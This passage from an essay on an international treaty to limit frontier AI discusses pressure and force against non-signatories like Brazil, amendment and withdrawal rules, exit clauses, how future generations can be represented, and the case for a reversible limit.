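Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign their draft treaty. Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. So far the two countries have been much less ambitious. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that in November they were still developing the incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on, and planned to exchange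 advice on testing. These measures resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues propose, and they require nothing of other countries.

### Persuasion, trade pressure and force

If Brazil decides not to join, the members could first try to persuade it, for example by offering security guarantees or access to monitored AI facilities. An offer doesn't bind Brazil, because if Brazil turns it down, its position will be unchanged.

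Trade pressure is harder to refuse. Members would by default deny Brazil AI chips and the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips. Brazil has taken on no legal duty, and apart from any trade agreements, nobody is obliged to sell it chips. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors for AI, so Brazil would have almost nowhere else to buy them and would be bound in practice. Under the draft as written, Brazilians could still rent computing power in member countries, though the paper suggests that members could end this too.

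If an export ban on chips did not work, members could move on to economic sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. These need more justification than the export ban, because they harm people who have nothing to do with AI.

As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A member could take them against any country, whether or not it had joined the agreement, if there were credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence or about to try. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Brazil would not have made that promise, and under Article 34 the other states can't make it on Brazil's behalf.

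Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That right applies when "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. Applying it to a training run that might produce something dangerous would stretch it much further.

The moral argument for force is better than the legal one. If a single country could cause everyone's death, its refusal to sign a treaty can't give it permission to go ahead, just as a tenant who refuses to sign the building's safety rules still may not store explosives in his flat. But the tenant's duty comes from the danger to his neighbours, and he would have it even if there were no rules. Force may make a country obey a treaty it hasn't signed without making it a party to that treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar situation, in which countries deter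 one another from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage, without any agreement.

A signature obtained by coercion may not be valid. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. If Brazil signed because it needed chips, it would probably be legally bound, but it would not be if it signed because it feared an unlawful air strike.

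The draft also creates a conflict of interest. The Executive Council would review each strike afterward, and its first two members would be the countries most capable of carrying one out. Asking the UN Security Council first would be fairer. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and in 2004 the Security Council used this power to require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States and China could still veto anything aimed at themselves, but thirteen other countries would take part in the decision. Under the draft, members should normally appeal to the Security Council before using force, but they don't need its approval.

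Members also have a practical reason to prefer consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that checking compliance requires some participation from the countries being monitored. Members could bomb a data centre they know about more easily than they could find out whether a country has a second one.

Taiwan is an especially difficult case. The agreement would depend on monitoring its chip factories, and the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips they make each year. Taiwan might not be able to join as a state, because China claims it as its own territory. The authors suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would be a kind of express consent. But a council on which Beijing has a veto could then limit Taiwan's most important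 industry, so Taiwan ought to have a vote on decisions about chip production, whatever name it participates under.

### Governments that inherit a treaty

Even a country that joins willingly would be agreeing to later amendments it could not read in advance. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a member that rejects it unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this one does. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote.

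The limits would probably have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the research ban failed to slow this, then after three years a developer could do with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP what had taken 10^24. The council would have to lower the limit by a factor of 27 to hold AI at the same level of ability. A country that signed in 2027 would be accepting limits for 2030 that nobody had written yet, much as the Google Books class would have licensed uses that did not yet exist.

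The agreement has no end date, and leaving it would be possible but difficult. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. These conditions are reasonable, since a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection, and leave. But the right to leave is of little use to a government that must give up its chips to exercise it.

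In July 2026, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how such an agreement should end. He distinguishes relaxing a limit, for example by allowing larger training runs, from terminating the agreement altogether. He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mostly covered what happens when one country wants to leave early. He then compared several ways out:

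| Way out | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date | Everyone can tell when it has arrived | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it does |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | A country can act on a changed view of its interests | Others may dispute its reasons |
| Enough progress on safety | It follows the actual danger most closely | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |
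| A period without AI accidents | People can measure it | Someone could stage an accident, and calm under the limit may not last without it |
| A single international AI project | It would end the race between companies | It needs a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented |

He recommends combining some of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

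Suppose a government joins a treaty in 2027 and loses an election in 2029 to a party that campaigned against the treaty. The new government is still bound, because a treaty binds the state rather than the politicians who signed it. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only in narrow circumstances, which don't include a lost election. If it has one, later governments can withdraw, and some have. Richard Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and George W. Bush took the United States out of it thirty years later. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and left again.

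The end date affects whether supporters or opponents of the limit have to persuade the other side. Under the 2025 draft, the limit continues by default and either the United States or China can block a change, while under Finke's proposal it ends unless the members agree to keep it. Finke's version gives later voters a real decision, but the limit could also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 without a replacement.

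Leaving an AI treaty also affects others more than opting out of a class action does. An author who leaves a settlement changes little for most of the others. If the United States left an AI treaty and started racing, everyone would bear the danger, including people in countries that had stayed in. This is a reason to make exit slower for the countries with the most chips, for which a uniform four months seems too short.

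### Speaking for people who are not yet born

The healthy asbestos workers were alive to read a notice, but nobody can notify people who will be born in 2060 or let them opt out. Governments have tried several substitutes for notice and opting out.

One way to represent later generations is to appoint an official guardian. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. Public bodies must generally follow the recommendations or explain why not, but the commissioner can't veto anything. The best-known test was a plan for a motorway around Newport, costing more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and in 2019 Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it, although the inspector at a public inquiry had recommended going ahead. Howe may have influenced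 him, but he gave the cost and the damage to protected wetlands as his reasons, and many other people had raised those.

A guardian also depends on living politicians to create the post and keep it filled. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001, with power to comment on bills, but left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended.

Another substitute is to let someone sue on behalf of later generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of Filipino children, through their parents, asked the courts to cancel the government's logging licences. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that they could sue for themselves and for generations not yet born. The famous ruling didn't cancel any licences, because the court sent the case back for trial and the plaintiffs did not pursue it. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan later called it a pyrrhic victory, pointing out that the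 children could have sued on their own behalf anyway.

Better evidence comes from Germany, where the Constitutional Court found part of a climate law unconstitutional in 2021. The law left so much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030 that later cuts might severely restrict people's freedom. Within months, parliament raised the target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55 to 65 percent. However, the successful plaintiffs were living people, many of them young, and the court did not recognise a right of unborn people to sue. The most effective representatives available to later generations may be people who will be alive for much of the future in question.

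The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. Governments promised to consider later generations' interests and to meet a few years later to review their progress. The declaration is not legally binding and does not give later generations a representative who could challenge a decision. It is hard to identify a decision it has changed.

Expiry dates and review clauses leave part of the decision to people who will be alive later. For example, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to obtain a stronger review process and a promise to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. In exchange, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so later generations will not have an expiry deadline to bargain with. Governments finished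 negotiating the test ban the next year, but it has never come into force.

An AI treaty could combine these substitutes. A guardian could publish an opinion before each renewal, and members could be required to answer it before voting. This would not amount to consent, but some interests of people in 2060 are easy to guess. They will want to be alive and will probably want to make some decisions for themselves.

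### Keeping the choice open

These two interests are the basis of an argument for limiting AI now. People can lift a limit if they later regret it, but if they build a superintelligence that escapes human control, there may be no second chance to decide. Scher and colleagues think such a loss of control could end in human extinction. When the people most affected by a choice can't be asked, there is a good case for the option they could later reverse.

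The argument applies only to systems that people could not switch off or recall. It doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, although a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take them back.

Delay isn't completely reversible either, because some people would die waiting for treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would immediately prevent one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be 3.75 points. Scher and colleagues start from a 10 percent risk. A delay that halved this risk would be worthwhile in both cases, even without counting anyone born later, but a delay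 that barely changed it would not be.

The costs also fall on different people than in *Amchem*, where people who were already ill stood to gain at the expense of those who would fall ill later. A limit on AI would make people who are ill now wait longer for cures, partly for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Those who are ill now can speak for themselves, but most of them live in countries with no seat on the Executive Council. The draft would reduce their losses by leaving research on specific uses such as drug discovery unrestricted, and by letting officials approve larger training runs for medicine. How much this helps depends on whether the cures would come from specialised systems or from the general-purpose ones that the treaty would ban.

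The limit might also be harder to lift than the argument assumes. Under the draft, the United States and China must both agree to relax it, so either government could keep it in place for everyone. The drafters admit that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. After thirty years, inspectors and ministries would have their own reasons to keep the system going.

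A treaty that relies on being reversible should therefore be practical to reverse. The other members could vote at fixed dates on whether to relax the limit, with a large majority able to overrule a single council member. Having the limit expire automatically would be riskier, because the danger might have grown by then.
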